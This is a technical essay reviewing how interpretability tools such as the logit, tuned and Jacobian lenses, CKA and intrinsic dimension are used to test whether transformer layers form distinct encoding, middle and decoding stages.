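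Large rotations are unlikely for two reasons. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so by default it leaves the existing directions unchanged. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. But these are only tendencies, and many small changes can add up to a large rotation. Researchers still often attribute failed early readings to the choice of directions. For example, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes early representations as not yet rotated into output coordinates.

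### Training a map for each layer

The GPT-2 result does not hold for every model. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21. How quickly the input token disappears from the readings also varies by model. In BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, it was often the top reading through more than half the layers, which is close to what nostalgebraist had expected of GPT-2.

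The lens was also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged its readings over many positions and compared the result with the model's final predictions, averaged in the same way. The two averages would match if the lens favoured no token unduly, but in GPT-Neo 2.7B they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, despite the large difference in model size.

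Their remedy was the tuned lens, which puts a trained affine map in front of the logit lens:

tuned reading(l) = softmax(W · Norm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l)))

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. The vector represents what the remaining layers would add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix can undo a change of directions, like the rotation in the example. Belrose and colleagues started each map as the identity and trained it to minimise the average KL divergence between the reading and the model's final prediction. Training doesn't use the correct next token, so the lens can't learn facts from it that the model lacks.

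"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested the method on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens did, and with much less bias. In Pythia 12B, a map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, with a penalty that tended to grow as the layers became less alike. Most of the change in directions was therefore gradual. But the statistics of the hidden states often shifted sharply at the final layer, and that shift alone could cause a sudden late improvement under the logit lens.

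The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer at which Pythia 12B's top answer to each example stopped changing, and compared it with how late in training the model had learned the example. On QQP, the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 under the tuned lens and −0.34 under the logit lens. Examples learned early in training therefore tended to settle at earlier layers under the tuned lens but at later layers under the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

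But a trained map doesn't always help. *LatentLens* (2026) compared the lenses at the positions that hold pieces of an image in language models that take images as input. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points for one pair of language model and image encoder, and lowered it for the other three. The paper's own method did far better than either lens, so the hidden states contained something readable. A map trained to match the final output can only recover what the final output at that position reveals. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tests whether open models can help explain closed ones, found that replacing the logit lens with a tuned one changed its results on yes-or-no questions little, though this was a small check with one random seed.

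Even an accurate reading might rely on information that the model does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the logit lens "fundamentally correlational rather than causal". Belrose and colleagues ran two experiments to try to rule this out for the tuned lens.

In one test, they looked for the directions in the hidden state that mattered most to the lens. They erased each direction by replacing its value with the average over the dataset, then erased the same directions in the model itself. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the ranking of directions by their effect on the lens closely matched the ranking by their effect on the model's output (correlation 0.89). No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model.

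The other experiment tested whether changing the hidden state shifts the lens's reading and the model's output in the same direction. In Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the values along the ten most important directions at a layer with those from a different text. The resulting changes in the reading and the output agreed better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

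These experiments show that the lens relies on information the model also uses, but not that the model has already turned this information into a prediction. For example, in "the capital of France is", erasing "France" at any depth before the model computes "Paris" would disrupt both the lens's prediction and the model's output.

### When the map makes the prediction itself

Suppose instead that the state (2, 0) in the rotation example means only that the current token is A, that B nearly always follows A in ordinary text, and that a later layer predicts the next token. Training would still produce the same map, since turning (2, 0) into (0, 2) matches the final output, and the tuned lens would again give B a probability of 0.79. We therefore can't tell from this probability whether the map undid a change of directions or made the prediction itself.

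According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues raise a similar objection to the tuned lens. It tends to skip to the final answer on prompts that need an unstated intermediate step. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they propose the Jacobian lens, which uses a layer's average effect on present and later outputs rather than a map trained to match the prediction.

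*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) may show the same effect in a worked example. It traces how a model completes Dickens's line "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times" by reading what individual components add to the hidden state. Under the logit lens, the components that lead from "best" to "worst" are legible only in layers 9 to 11. Under a tuned lens, a component in layer 3 already promotes "worst", and one in layer 5 reads as "opposite". The paper interprets the layer 5 component as an antonym operation in the middle of the stack.

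Oddly, though, the answer appears two layers before the operation that should produce it. The map may be predicting the answer before the model has computed it, or the model may have memorised the sentence and not need to compute the antonym. Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia 12B's readings become confident very early in the same sentence, and they suspected memorisation.

### Early guesses at common words

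The same doubt affects the most detailed account of early predictions. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model first predicts common words and later revises them using the context. The paper applies the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as each predicts the next token at random points in Wikipedia articles. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the lens's top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% for the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of these early predictions. When the top token after the first layer was outside the thousand most frequent, the model replaced it nearly every time.

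Gupta and colleagues explain that a model with little information does best by guessing the most common words, but a lens with little information would do the same. If the hidden state contained nothing useful about the next token, the best lens would ignore it and always return the same distribution. The distribution that minimises the average KL divergence from the model's final predictions is the average of those predictions, in which common tokens rank highest. The lens's top token would then be a word like "the" at every position, whether or not any layer had promoted it.

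The logit lens gives the opposite result on the same layers. Its early readings are mostly rare tokens, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure on early hidden states, since most of the vocabulary is rare. They defend the tuned lens by showing that it gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer does, but a lens that ignored the hidden state would also pass this test. They also argue that a bias in the training would affect all layers equally, but a default guess matters most in early layers, where the hidden state is least informative.

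The best check was to retrain the lens for Pythia 6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. A lens that ignored the hidden state should then almost never return "the". In the early layers, however, "the" was still the second most common top reading, which suggests that the early hidden states themselves favour common words. Some doubt remains because the lens's map changes the whole hidden state and can't set each token's score separately. If common words have similar rows in the unembedding, training on "of" and "and" could also raise the score of "the".

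The same doubt applies to their results on different kinds of words. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked token in the readings at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. If the lens returns "the" by default, the model will appear to have predicted "the" early wherever "the" turns out to be right. Gupta and colleagues also recorded when the token reached the top for the last time and found similar results, but this measure would also give an early layer if no other token displaced the default.

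The results for facts are harder to explain this way, because names are rarely default guesses. When Pythia 6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. This fits the idea that a model has little left to compute once it has begun a name. Such variation can also blur any curve averaged over many tokens.

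Gupta and colleagues also compared multiple-choice questions, which the model answers with a letter from A to D, with a sentiment task, which it answers with "positive" or "negative". Under the tuned lens, the permitted answers rose to the top in roughly the first half of the stack, and the later layers selected one of them. The researchers then tested this without a lens by inserting a hidden state from the sentiment task into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they inserted it in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When they inserted it in a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative", so by that layer the hidden state at the final position had fixed which task's answers were possible.

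In three of the four models, the switch came at about the depth that the tuned lens had indicated. In Llama 3 8B, it came earlier. The model already behaved as if its output were limited to the set of answers, but the lens readings included "neutral", which wasn't a permitted answer, and sometimes a lower-case letter. The researchers required an exact match with the permitted tokens, so the lens indicated the switch only at a later layer.

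### Where the curves bend

Lad and colleagues made the widest comparison of lens readings, applying the logit lens to GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. The entropy of the readings and their KL divergence from the final prediction both stay high until about half depth, then decline steadily. (In one sentence, the researchers describe the KL divergence as low in the earlier layers, which contradicts the later decline.) The decline is steeper and smoother in GPT-2 and the newer Phi models than in Pythia, and shallower in Phi-1 than in its successors.

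A long stretch with little progress followed by a decline fits the stage hypothesis better than it fits steady refinement. It also seems to conflict with nostalgebraist's account, although both studies used the same lens on GPT-2 XL. Part of the reason may be that nostalgebraist looked at a few passages, while Lad and colleagues used about a million tokens. Nostalgebraist's plots also emphasised the top guess, which can become sensible, and even correct, while most of the probability is still spread over other tokens.

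The sharpest fall in KL divergence coincides with the rise in prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues see this as evidence that these neurons form the prediction. But the two measures aren't independent, because both multiply something from a middle layer by the final unembedding. If the middle layers used rotated directions, the measures wouldn't detect the neurons that promote tokens or the predictions they build until the directions lined up with the output.

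Comparing the two lenses on one model gives some idea of how much this matters. Balogh measured how often each lens ranked the actual next token first in GPT-2 Small, whose 12 layers run from 0 to 11:

| Reading taken after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
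| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The 3.5% at the embedding can't come from the layers, since none has run yet. Always answering "the" would do about as well, because "the" makes up 4 to 5% of the Wikipedia text Gupta and colleagues used.

Both lenses show slow progress up to layer 4 and much faster progress after it. Layers 1 to 4 together add 2.9 points under the logit lens and 3.6 under the tuned lens, while layers 5 to 9 add 23.6 and 22.3. A change of directions that an affine map can undo therefore can't explain why progress speeds up at a relative depth of about 0.4. The last two layers, however, add 9.5 points under the logit lens but only 4.1 under the tuned lens, so a fixed map could do more than half of what they seem to contribute under the logit lens.

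Early layers contribute to the prediction even though progress there is slow. In Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update with the direction that would raise the loss. At every layer, the update had a component in the opposite direction at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with a cosine no larger than 0.05 in magnitude, but far stronger than expected by chance. The updates therefore satisfy the formal definition of iterative refinement, which doesn't require the predictions read from the hidden state to improve at each layer.

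### What a late rise in readability can mean

A late rise has at least three possible causes. The model may compute the answer late, it may have the answer earlier but convert it into a token late, or it may already have predicted the token in directions that don't yet match the unembedding. A tuned lens can test for the third possibility. If it is right, the lens's trained map should move most of the rise to an earlier layer. Even if the rise moves, the map may have done some of the predicting itself.

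If the tuned lens fails as well, the hidden state may still contain all the information needed to predict the next token. Suppose it stores two yes-or-no facts as x and y, each either 1 or −1, and the next token should be B if they agree and A if they don't. An affine map gives B a lead over A of the form ax + by + c. This lead adds up to 2c over the two cases in which the facts agree, and also over the two in which they disagree. To get all four cases right, the lead would have to be positive whenever the facts agree and negative whenever they disagree, so 2c would have to be both positive and negative. No affine lens can do this. A later layer has to combine the facts, so the computation happens late even though both facts were present much earlier.

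Late layers sometimes make a prediction worse, so they must do more than convert a finished result into a token. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave Gemma 4 E4B sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes in which each symbol depends on an unobserved state. The correct probabilities for the next symbol are known exactly for these sequences. Tuned-lens readings from the early to middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's own output was. The lens was trained to match that output, so it can't have learned the correct probabilities from its training. The paper suggests that later layers may bring in expectations from ordinary text that don't suit the artificial sequences.

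Belrose and colleagues found something similar in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models when the examples in the prompt had wrong answers. Accuracy under the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one, as though the late layers had shifted the prediction to match the bad examples. In Balogh's data, the tuned lens ranks the correct token first at some layer for 47% of tokens, but the model's final accuracy is 39%, so for about 8% of tokens a correct reading appears and is then lost. Some of these readings must be default guesses that happened to be right, since the lens makes a prediction at every layer.

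Evidence for late decoding has to show that the hidden state represents the content of the prediction before the token can be read from it. The word-sense probe gives some support for this, since it works best around the middle layers, where the entropy of the readings is still high. But a model can represent the sense of "bank" without having computed what comes next, so the result is also consistent with late computation. A translation prompt would better distinguish late decoding from late computation, because the concept could become readable before the word in the output language does.

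No lens of this kind can settle the question alone. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite the top token at a middle layer, and that they may rely on information that never ranks high as a token. A middle layer that works on such information would appear to do nothing under both lenses.

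## Do the layers fall into blocks with similar representations?

A lens detects only what resembles an output token. Comparing the layers' hidden states with each other doesn't have this limit because it doesn't involve the vocabulary. Researchers run many texts through the model and check whether texts with similar hidden states after layer 10 also have similar hidden states after layer 30. A separate middle stage would appear as a long run of layers in which mostly the same texts are similar to each other.

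### How CKA compares two layers

Put the hidden states after one layer into a matrix X, with a row for each text and a column for each coordinate. Put those after another layer into Y, with the texts in the same order. Then subtract each column's mean, so that every column sums to zero. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns exchanged, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed this score for comparing networks. They point out that the numerator equals a sum over all pairs of texts, in which each term is the pair's dot product in X times its dot product in Y. CKA is therefore the cosine between two tables of similarities among the texts, as the survey *Representation Potentials of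 Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it.

Suppose we compare layers on four texts, an English one and a French one about dogs, and an English one and a French one about taxes. One layer assigns 1 to English texts and −1 to French texts, while another assigns 1 to texts about dogs and −1 to texts about taxes. The numerator is then zero, so the CKA between these two layers is zero. A third layer that holds both values in separate coordinates has a CKA of 16/(4 × 5.66) = 0.71 with each of the first two.

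Rotating all the hidden states changes none of the dot products, so it doesn't change CKA. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because two networks trained from different random starting points have no common order of neurons. But two layers share a format only if the same directions carry the same information in both, and a rotation changes those directions. Layers that differ only by the 90° rotation that made the logit lens give misleading results would have a CKA of exactly 1.

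CKA can also be low when the format hasn't changed, because the score depends mostly on whichever distinctions are largest. Suppose two layers both encode language in the first coordinate and topic in the second. In one layer, language takes the values ±10 and topic ±1, and in the other the sizes are reversed. The sign of each coordinate gives the right answer in both layers, so the same probes work on both, but the CKA between the layers is 0.02.

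Kornblith and colleagues rejected measures that ignore such stretching. They proved that any such measure gives every pair of layers the same score when each layer has at least as many coordinates as there are texts and the texts' vectors are linearly independent. They also argued that the size of a component is informative, because separately trained networks develop similar large components.

### The blocks in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B

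In a heat map of the similarity matrix, each cell shows the CKA between two layers, and the diagonal is always 1. A block of similar layers appears as a bright square along the diagonal, with darker cells beside it. If the representations changed gradually across layers, the map would instead show a bright band along the diagonal that fades with distance from it.

Lad and colleagues found blocks in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B by comparing the hidden states at the last token of texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text. They inferred from the blocks that the layers within each one share a type of computation. They show the blocks' edges only in heat maps without layer numbers, so it is hard to tell whether an edge coincides with the bend in their lens curves at half depth.

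Lad and colleagues used an unbiased version of CKA, which leaves out each text's similarity to itself. This guards against a known fault of the ordinary formula, which can give two unrelated layers a score near 1 when there are far fewer texts than coordinates. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so both layers can produce almost the same table of similarities, with large values for each text with itself and roughly equal values everywhere else. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias.

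### What a stack without stages would look like

Residual connections raise similarity even when the sample is large. Imagine a model in which every layer adds one new feature to the residual stream. All the features have the same strength, are uncorrelated across texts, and stay in the stream once added. Scale the columns so that each has length 1, and compare layer k with a later layer m. The numerator of CKA is then k, because the layers have k features in common. The two norms in the denominator are √k and √m, so

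CKA = k / (√k · √m) = √(k/m)

This model has no stages, yet layers the same distance apart look more alike the deeper they are:

| Layers compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.32 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.71 |
| 30 and 40 | 0.87 |
| 70 and 80 | 0.94 |

If a heat map used its brightest colour for everything above 0.9, layers 65 to 80 would look like a block, and the first few layers would look like a separate early stage.

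Real layers can overwrite features and don't have to add equal amounts, but trained models have a similar tendency because the residual stream grows with depth. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that the usual penalty on large weights discourages this.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, observed the effect in untrained models. They ran randomly initialised 12-layer stacks repeatedly and compared the hidden states with those after many more repetitions. In the version closest to an ordinary transformer, the cosine similarity was high because the residual stream had grown so large that each layer's contribution hardly changed its direction, not because the states were settling down.

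A sharp edge would be better evidence of a stage, because steady growth doesn't produce one. Csordás and colleagues found an edge in Llama 3.1 70B using a different measurement, the cosine between what each layer adds and the stream it adds to. A value near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a positive value suggests that it strengthens existing content, and a negative value suggests that it erases it. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive for a while, then mostly negative through the rest of the first half. Near the middle of the stack, it switched abruptly to positive.

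Growth of the residual stream can't explain a change of sign. However, the measurement used only ten maths problems, and the cosine doesn't capture anything new that a layer writes while erasing or strengthening something else.

Another of their comparisons suggests that representations change gradually across layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the hidden states of a deep Qwen model from those of a shallower one. Each layer of the shallow model best predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the deep one. If the middle layers held interchangeable states, each middle layer of the shallow model should have predicted every middle layer of the deep one about equally well.

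### How a few large values can create a block

Some blocks with sharp edges don't reflect how most of the texts are arranged. Suppose that one of 1,000 texts has the value 100 along some direction in two layers, while the other 999 have 0. Along a second direction, those 999 vary with a typical size of 1, but their patterns in the two layers are unrelated. The single text contributes about 100⁴, or 10⁸, to the numerator of CKA, and the rest contribute nothing. Each norm in the denominator is about √(10⁸ + 10⁶), so CKA is 10⁸/(10⁸ + 10⁶) = 0.99, whereas it would be 0 without that text.

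If one layer writes such a value and a much later layer removes it, the layers in between will form a block with sharp edges at those two depths. A coordinate in which many texts differ by large amounts can have the same effect, as the example with language and topic showed.

A large value shared by all the texts affects a plain cosine between hidden states but not CKA, because CKA removes it by subtracting the column means. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1.

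The −1 is no more informative than the 0.99, because any two different vectors point in opposite directions once one subtracts their mean. The same constraint applies in a weaker form to larger sets. Take n vectors v₁ to vₙ that sum to zero and all have length r. The squared length of their sum is zero, and multiplying it out gives

0 = n·r² + n(n − 1)·r²·c

where c is the average cosine over all pairs of different vectors. Hence

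c = −1/(n − 1)

After the mean is subtracted, the average cosine between pairs of vectors must be −0.5 for three vectors and about −0.14 for eight. It is close to zero only in large sets. A study that measures cosines between representations of the same sentence in eight languages therefore has to compare them with −0.14 if it subtracts the mean over those eight vectors, and with the size of the shared component if it doesn't.

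### The valley in the middle

Very large values occur in the middle layers and may explain the best-known change in the shape of the hidden states. We can measure this shape within one prompt by stacking the hidden states of its tokens into a matrix, without subtracting the mean. Each squared singular value is the hidden states' total squared length along one of the matrix's main directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, whose entropy is low when a few directions hold almost all of the squared length.

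*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) reported that this entropy falls sharply in the middle layers of Pythia models and recovers later. The drop was deeper in larger models and developed gradually during training, while the earliest layers changed little. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found a similar high-low-high pattern in newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy dropped sharply after the first layer and peaked around layer 27 of 32, and in Qwen3 4B it peaked at layer 28 of 36.

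In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) offer a mechanical explanation for the fall in entropy in the middle layers. In the early layers, the hidden state at the first token, usually a special marker for the beginning of the text, grows until it is a thousand or more times as long as the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that such large values, which other researchers had named massive activations, make the entropy fall. The fall therefore doesn't by itself show that the middle layers discard the details of the wording and keep an abstract summary.

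Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and c = M/R. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others align with the first. The largest squared singular value is at least as large as the total squared length along any one direction. Along the first token's own direction, this total is M + αR, so

p₁ ≥ (c + α)/(c + 1)

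In a prompt of 100 tokens with perpendicular hidden states of equal length, the entropy is log 100, or about 4.6. If the first hidden state becomes a thousand times as long and the other 99 don't change, p₁ rises to 0.9999 and the entropy falls to about 0.0015.

So a valley in the entropy doesn't by itself mean that the model has compressed its representation of the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that αR stays small compared with M throughout the valley, so nearly all of the effect comes from one token. Consistent with this, Skean and colleagues found only mild compression in the outputs of attention and MLP sublayers, and the sharp drop appeared after these outputs were added to the residual stream.

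The large vector also affects attention. Many heads in the middle layers direct most of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Heads copy very little from that position, so a head that attends mostly to it does almost nothing. To test the connection, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's MLP adds at the first token in Llama 3 8B. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from at least 85% to zero.

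They propose three phases on this basis. In the first 20% of the layers, attention spreads widely and mixes information between tokens. From 20% to 85% of the way through, the large vector is present and mixing mostly stops. In the last 15%, the hidden states become closer in length, and many heads attend to the current token or the one before it.

The start of the middle phase is one of the sharpest boundaries measured in these models. In Pythia 410M, the change came at layer 5 of 24 regardless of the input, so it can't be an artifact of averaging over prompts. But its depth varies between models, from the first layer to about a fifth of the way through. The later boundary is less distinct, because the other tokens' hidden states begin to grow 40% to 60% of the way through, long before the last phase.

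The claim that mixing stops at the first boundary also seems too strong. In Llama 3 8B, the large vector appears after a single layer, whereas detokenization takes several layers in many models. Blayney and colleagues note that Llama models can mix a lot of information in their middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues themselves found that sinks in the middle layers vary in strength between prompts.

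*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found no clear valley and much weaker sinks in models with gated attention, which adds a control on what attention passes on. This suggests that the valley does not mark an indispensable stage of abstraction, since a change to the attention mechanism can remove it.

### Why middle layers make good embeddings

Using the hidden states for other tasks gives stronger evidence of abstraction in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues used each layer's output as a summary of a text and scored it on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts or grouping similar ones. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average gain was 2 to 16 points, depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models and found the best results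 at relative depths of 0.25 to 0.75.

They attribute this to compression, since texts should be easier to separate when a few directions hold the relevant features. But in several models, intermediate layers outperform the last without clear compression. BERT's entropy stays high throughout, and Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention, has a fairly flat entropy curve. Blayney and colleagues studied looped models, which run one block of layers several times in a single pass, and also found good intermediate layers for probing without consistent compression.

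A simpler explanation is that the last layers discard general information about the text to make room for information about a particular next token. This would fit the decoding claim, and experiments on images give it some support. Skean and colleagues found that representations improved steadily up to the last layer in four image transformers that were not trained to predict the next part of an image. A fifth, trained to predict image patches in order, had its best layer in the middle and also had an entropy valley. BERT is hard to reconcile with any explanation that depends on predicting text in order, because it isn't trained to do that.

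Good performance in the middle layers is also weak evidence that they form a block. The score would be high there even if it rose slowly to a peak at half depth and then declined slowly.

### A peak at the depth of the valley

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found expansion at roughly the depths where Skean and colleagues found compression. This expansion is in intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary in a small neighbourhood. A curved sheet of paper in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although each of its points has three coordinates.

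One can estimate the dimension d from distances alone, because the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ. To reach twice as many neighbours, one has to go 2^(1/d) times as far, which is 2 times on a line, 1.41 on a sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The estimator that Cheng and colleagues used compares such distances and finds the d that best fits them.

They applied it to the last token of 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and the Pile, in five 32-layer models. The intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10, although each hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models, a peak in this dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, smaller peak appeared near the output.

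An expansion and a compression can coexist because the two measures describe different sets of vectors. The entropy describes all the tokens in one prompt, including the first token's very long vector. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many different passages, so that vector wasn't in their data. Intrinsic dimension also doesn't depend on overall size. Stretching a set of points a thousandfold in one direction makes the entropy collapse, but the points may still vary in many directions within a small neighbourhood.

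Cheng and colleagues then used probes to find out what changes at the peak. Probes for surface properties, such as the length of the text, began to fail around the start of the peak. Probes that detect swapped words or an implausible word in a sentence came close to their best accuracy within it. Both changes came later in OPT, as did the peak. Probes that detect whether a particular word is present tended to lose accuracy at the peak and regain it afterwards, as one would expect if the model returns to specific words near the output.

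This is some of the better evidence for an encoding stage that ends, because the geometry and the probe results change together in models whose peaks lie at different depths. It is less informative about whether there is a long, stable middle. For each layer, Cheng and colleagues counted how many of the following layers preserved its neighbourhoods, meaning which texts lie closest to which. The count dipped at the peak, so hidden states were changing faster there than elsewhere. They interpret the dip as the boundary between the work done at the peak and later work, but it is hard to see how the same layers could also be the stable middle of a large block.

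The edges of the peak also depend partly on convention. Cheng and colleagues place its end at the first inflection point after the maximum, and its start at the last layer before the maximum where the curve is at least as high as it is at the end. Their comparison of layers depended on the similarity measure. Linear CKA broadly agreed with the measure they preferred, but two other common measures gave no interpretable pattern.

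They also found that models with an earlier peak tend to predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's start and prediction error. This correlation is based on only 15 points, from five models each measured on three collections of text. All three late peaks come from OPT, so the correlation may mostly reflect that one model.

### Controls that could rule out an artefact

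What makes the peak more convincing than a heat map of blocks is that Cheng and colleagues compared it with cases where it should disappear. On text with its tokens in random order, which preserves how often each token occurs but destroys grammar and meaning, the intrinsic dimension stayed low in every layer. The peak was also absent before training and grew as training went on. The same kinds of control would work for blocks:

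| Control | If blocks still appear, their likely cause is |
|---|---|
| An untrained model of the same design | The architecture, including the way each layer adds to the stream |
| Simulated layers that add random vectors as long as the trained model's real updates | The sizes of the updates, whatever they contain |
| The trained model on shuffled text | Individual tokens, their frequency or their position |
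| The trained model with the texts in a different random order for each layer | Too few texts for the number of coordinates |

Outliers need a different test because they can be present in the trained model and absent from every control. One can recompute the matrix without the texts that have the longest centred vectors, and again after giving every coordinate the same spread. A block that reflects most of the texts should still appear both times. Lad and colleagues use the last token of each text, which keeps the huge vector at the start out of their comparison. But massive activations also occur at delimiters, such as punctuation marks, and some texts may end on one.

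### Stable geometry and shared computation

If the blocks in GPT-2 XL passed all of these tests, we would know that the relative positions of most texts change little over many layers, but not that the layers do the same kind of work. One layer might add whether the subject is plural, the next whether the sentence is a question, and the next the name of a city. If each addition were small compared with what the stream already held, the CKA between any two of these layers would be close to 1, even though they had no computation in common.

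Layers can also share a computation without forming a block. A looped model runs the same layers, with the same weights, several times. Blayney and colleagues compared attention patterns in four such models over eight loops. Each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern in the other loops, so the similarity matrix showed diagonal stripes one loop apart. Looking for blocks would miss this repetition, because a block groups adjacent layers.

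## Does the Jacobian lens find a separate middle stage?

CKA compares layers without showing what their hidden states contain. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed the Jacobian lens, which is meant to show anything the model could put into words later, even if it isn't about to. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they use it to divide the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" regions, which correspond roughly to the encoding, middle and decoding stages.

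The term "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run separately and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once. The analogy is useful for the question of stages because a workspace needs a format that many components can read and write.

### From a derivative to a list of words

Suppose we make a small change to the hidden state at position t after layer l. Later layers pass the change on, and attention spreads it to later positions. The final hidden state at a position t′ changes in proportion to it. The Jacobian is the matrix of these proportions, with a row for each coordinate of the final state and a column for each coordinate of the state after layer l.

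A Jacobian describes one pair of positions in one prompt. It therefore mixes what the model tends to do with a piece of information in general and what it does with it here. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. With h(l, t) for the hidden state at position t after layer l, and L for the last layer,

J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

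The lens then uses J(l) in place of all the remaining layers:

Jacobian reading(l) = softmax(W · Norm(J(l) · h(l)))

Each row of W · J(l) is a direction in the hidden state for one vocabulary token, called the token's "lens direction". Pushing the hidden state along this direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measure the effect on the second-to-last layer's output by default, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings.

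If J(l) were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens's map, J(l) comes from the model's own derivatives.

Suppose, for example, that a late neuron reads a value x from the hidden state and adds max(0, x − 1) to the score of some token. In ordinary text, x is 0 at 99 positions out of 100 and 2 at the other, so the neuron adds either 0 or 1. The line x/2 gives both values exactly, so a tuned lens at an earlier layer can learn it and show the token before the neuron acts. The neuron's derivative, however, is 0 at 99 positions and 1 at the other, which averages to 0.01. Where x is 2, the Jacobian lens therefore adds 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 to the token's score, while the neuron adds 1.

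The lenses' readings of Sonnet 4.5 differ in the same way. On a question that required identifying Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from a relative depth of 0.38 onward, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known unstated step, and the Jacobian lens recovered the step most reliably on all six. It was also the worst at predicting the model's next token, as one would expect, since it isn't trained to do so.

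The comparison also supports the suspicion that early tuned-lens readings are often default guesses. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its constant term, which is the same for every input. This doesn't settle whether the same is true of Pythia 6.9B, where results from Gupta and colleagues' retrained lens suggested otherwise.

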